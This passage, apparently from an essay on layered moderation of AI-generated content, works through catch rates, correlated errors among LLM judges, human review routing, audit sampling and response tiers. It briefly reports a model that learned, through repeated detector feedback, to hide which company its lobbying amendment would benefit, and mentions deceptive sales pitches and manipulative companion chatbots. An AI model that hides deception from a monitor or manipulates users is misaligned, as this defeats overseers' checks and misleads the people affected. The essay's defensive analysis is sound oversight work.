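If the deeper check runs only on outputs the filter flags, the system catches 300 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 36 harmful outputs. That is fewer than the 60 the filter catches alone, even though the deeper check is much better, because both now have to flag an output. This arrangement clears false alarms well, and the deeper check has to run on only 157 outputs. But 88% of the final flags are correct, so a manager who looked only at them might not suspect that the system had missed 264 harmful outputs.

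If both checks read every output, a harmful one gets through only when both miss it. That happens to 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of the harmful outputs, so the system catches the other 68%, or 204. But the system also raises many false alarms. The deeper check alone flags 485 harmless outputs and 180 harmful ones, so if a company automatically removed everything that check flagged, nearly three quarters of the removals would be mistakes.

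*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a paper by TikTok engineers, describes the company's two-stage system for moderating video. A lightweight router compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk videos and screens out 97.5% of videos. A language model that can interpret video then checks the rest. This takes about 1.5% as much computing as running the larger model on everything. In a live test on 12 kinds of violation, automatic moderation actions rose by 41%, and precision, the share of flags that are correct, improved by 19%.

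The router compares meaning rather than looking for slurs, so it should miss less implicit harm than a keyword list would, but it could still drop a new joke that resembles nothing in its bank. The accuracy test doesn't measure such misses, because all 50,000 of its videos came from what the router had passed on. The engineers acknowledge a risk of missed violations. The router also keeps only 2.5% of its input, which would be 250 of the 10,000 invented outputs, so even a perfect router would drop at least 50 of the 300 harmful ones.

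TikTok has to process hundreds of millions of new videos a day, so it can hardly avoid using some kind of router. For text, cost is a weaker reason to skip the deeper check. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. The model answered ten questions about each of 142,658 news comments for $3.80. At that price, checking all 10,000 outputs would cost about 25 cents.

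On 56 of the comments, only one of 14 larger models was significantly more accurate than the cheap model, though the test was too small to show that the others were no better. The cheap model was also badly overconfident. When it rated a comment 97% likely to be toxic, on average only 49% of people had called it toxic. A company could use such a model to choose which outputs to review, but shouldn't let it remove them.

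### Checks that miss the same things

The figure of 204 depends on the two checks making independent errors. If the deeper check catches everything that the filter catches, adding the filter gains nothing and the total is 180. For a correlation of ρ between their errors, the share of harmful outputs that both miss is:

0.8 × 0.4 + ρ × √(0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6)

With a correlation of 0.2, this is about 36%, and the system catches 192. Some correlation is likely because polite wording can mislead both checks, and both may lack the pharmacy's records.

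A company might try to solve this by asking several models and counting votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much that helps. They used five open models with two prompts each, which gave ten LLM judges, and asked which of two answers was better. The average correlation between the judges' errors was about 0.21. The number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence is:

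n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten judges, that comes to about 3.5.

The strongest models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a general test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using models from three companies therefore did not provide three independent checks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar errors.

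Suppose the company adds a second deeper check that also catches 60% of the harmful outputs. If the two deeper checks made independent errors, together they would catch 252 of the 300. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, they would catch only 212. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between leading models and smaller open ones, and at that level the two checks would catch 247. But a smaller model would probably catch fewer than 60%, which would cancel some of that gain.

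Mixing models did help on a set of comparisons about safety. A majority vote of six leading models was right 67% of the time, and adding five smaller models raised this to 71%. But on the general test, the three models from different companies did better by themselves than the mixed group of 11. None of these comparisons involved judging whether a joke was demeaning, so the correlations for jokes could be quite different.

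Giving a check new information, such as the product's records, may help more than adding another model. A second model that reads only Maya's chat would lack the same information as the first. Hossain and colleagues did not test this, because they gave all their judges the same material.

### Choosing what people review

Running both checks on every output flags 781 outputs. A person would need 13 hours to review them at a minute each. A company could save time by sending reviewers only the outputs for which the model's confidence is low, but this can fail for satire.

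Yadav assigned a loss of 5 to leaving up a toxic comment, 1 to removing a harmless one and 0.5 to having a person review it. If p is the probability that a comment is toxic, the expected loss is 5p for leaving it up and 1 − p for removing it. Review has the lowest expected loss only when p is between 0.1 and 0.5.

Yadav set p to the share of people who had called the comment toxic. The rule would therefore automatically remove a joke that 60% of people find toxic, even though 40% don't. This follows correctly from the costs, but it keeps some of the most disputed jokes from the people who could consider their context.

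A site that wants human judgment on disputed jokes needs a way to find them. Ranking comments by the model's own confidence placed a highly disputed comment above a less disputed one only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Yadav instead asked the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, and averaged how unsure it was about each. This ranked the comments correctly 75% of the time.

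The same method fell to 52% on hate speech from another platform. Questions about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person also scored only 52% on the original comments. A humor site therefore can't assume that asking "Is this sarcastic?" will identify the jokes that divide its readers. It would have to test its questions on jokes its own reviewers have labeled.

Another method is to predict when the model is wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small model to do this from a language model's probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it called the evidence or the policy inconclusive. When GPT-4o mini moderated text, the best simple confidence rule led to 331 human reviews and an estimated cost of $132 for errors and reviews. The trained model reduced these to 148 reviews and $38. Trusting GPT-4o mini without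 any review would have cost $127, less than the simple rule.

With two of the nine language models, the new method cost more on videos than having no reviewers. The researchers based the cost of an error on the revenue a company loses when customers leave. By that measure, a joke that insults people who aren't customers costs almost nothing, so a platform that adopted the method would have to set its own costs.

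Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases to senior reviewers when the evidence is inconclusive, and using cases where the policy is inconclusive to improve the rules. Maya's chat would go to someone who can get the pharmacy's records. The "bar" joke would go to whoever decides whether a familiar stereotype counts as demeaning, because more evidence wouldn't settle that. In their tests, allowing "inconclusive evidence" and "inconclusive policy" as answers reduced costs, but the tests didn't show that handling the two kinds of cases separately led to better decisions.

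Routing should also depend on the task and the audience, because a toxicity score can be near zero for both an honest pitch and a dishonest one. A company that trains its model on sales alone, as El and Zou did with simulated buyers, has good reason to check every pitch for deception. A health product or a companion app for teenagers justifies a closer check than a caption about the weather. This recommendation is based on how the harm arises; Bachar and colleagues tested routing by likely error, not by task or audience.

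### Sampling what nothing flagged

When both checks read everything, the example system leaves 9,219 outputs unflagged. About 96 of them are harmful, but the company can't tell that from the flags. Appeals won't reveal them either, because people appeal only when their posts are removed. User reports help somewhat, but Maya can't report an omission she doesn't know about.

The company can estimate how many unflagged outputs are harmful by having people review a random sample. In a sample of 500, they would find about five harmful outputs, which would be consistent with anything from about 30 to 215 in the full set. Reviewing 2,000 would narrow the range to roughly 60 to 150.

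A better plan is to sample more heavily where harm is likely. Suppose 60 of the 96 missed outputs are among 1,000 unflagged jokes that mention a social group. If reviewers read 250 of those jokes and 250 of the other outputs, they would find about 16 harmful ones for the same work. When estimating the total, the company has to correct for the heavier sampling of jokes. It also has to keep some random sampling, or it could miss kinds of harm it didn't expect.

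Reviewers should record stereotyping, demeaning framing and deception separately. If the company combines them into a single count of "harmful" outputs, a fall in slurs could hide a rise in false discounts. The sampling arithmetic is standard, but the accuracy of the results depends on whether reviewers can recognize the harm. Someone who reads the sleep tablet pitch without the product's records would mark it as harmless, which would make the estimated miss rate too low.

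### Matching the response to the harm

Because the checks produce so many false alarms, the company can't automatically remove everything they flag. Its response should depend on how severe the harm would be and how certain it is that the content is harmful.

| Possible harm | Fairly certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, such as a hidden risk to a driver | Block or remove it | Hold it until someone with the facts has checked it |
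| Moderate, such as a fake clip of a politician | Label it or limit its reach, and remove it if it also breaks another rule | Send it to a person before recommending it widely |
| Mild, such as a familiar stereotype in a caption | Rewrite it, if the company's own model wrote it | Leave it up and include it in the next audit |

A label works best when it gives readers a fact they lack, such as that a clip is AI-generated. It helps less with a demeaning joke, because readers already understand the insult. Limiting a post's reach leaves it available, but its writer may not notice the limit, so the platform has to tell the writer. Otherwise, the writer may not know there is anything to appeal.

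Rewriting suits a company's own chatbot because it doesn't remove anyone else's speech. But the company shouldn't keep sending the detector's objections back to the model until the text passes. In the lobbying experiment by Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, such feedback helped a model hide which company its amendment would benefit. A different check, preferably one that uses different information from the detector, should judge the final version.

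This scheme is a proposal based on the error rates above. A company could test it by randomly assigning similar borderline posts to different responses, then comparing complaints, successful appeals and how far the posts spread.

### Cost, delay, privacy and satire

Human review is likely to be the largest expense. Hartmann and colleagues cite research on outsourced moderators who earned as little as $1.80 an hour and faced severe mental health problems. Sending reviewers 781 outputs instead of 41 could harm them as well as cost more. That is a reason to improve the generator first, so that it produces fewer demeaning captions for people to review.

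Automated checks don't have to cause much delay. The model that Yadav tested usually returned a result in about a tenth of a second, fast enough to check a chatbot's reply before it is sent. Human review can take hours, so a company has to decide which content can wait. A caption for next week's post can wait, but Maya needs an answer during the chat. If the result is uncertain for a reply about the sleep tablet, the chatbot could give her the standard list of side effects instead of a custom pitch.

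Monitoring conversations raises a harder problem because it means keeping records of what people say about their health, politics or relationships. Some of this record-keeping is avoidable. To detect a chatbot that makes users feel guilty for leaving each night, a companion app could count the chatbot's manipulative goodnight messages without storing what the user wrote. It could also run the check on the user's phone and report only the count. Neither method would be enough for Maya's chat, where the problem depends on her early drive, so the company would have to keep that detail at least until the conversation ended.

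Reviewers will also disagree, particularly about jokes. Yadav treats a reviewer's decision as a judgment about policy rather than a correct answer the reviewer has found. On that view, two reviewers who disagree about the "bar" joke may both have understood it. Recording both labels would show the company that its policy is unclear, while forcing a single label would hide the problem and could train the next detector to be too certain.

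Satire is the strongest reason not to make every layer stricter. Suppose 200 of the 9,700 harmless outputs are satire, and the deeper check wrongly flags 30% of them instead of the usual 5%. It would then flag 60 pieces of satire instead of 10, but the overall false alarm rate would rise only from 5% to 5.5%, which a company might dismiss as a small change. A company should therefore measure false alarms on satire and advocacy separately, and have a person read each flagged piece in full before removing it.
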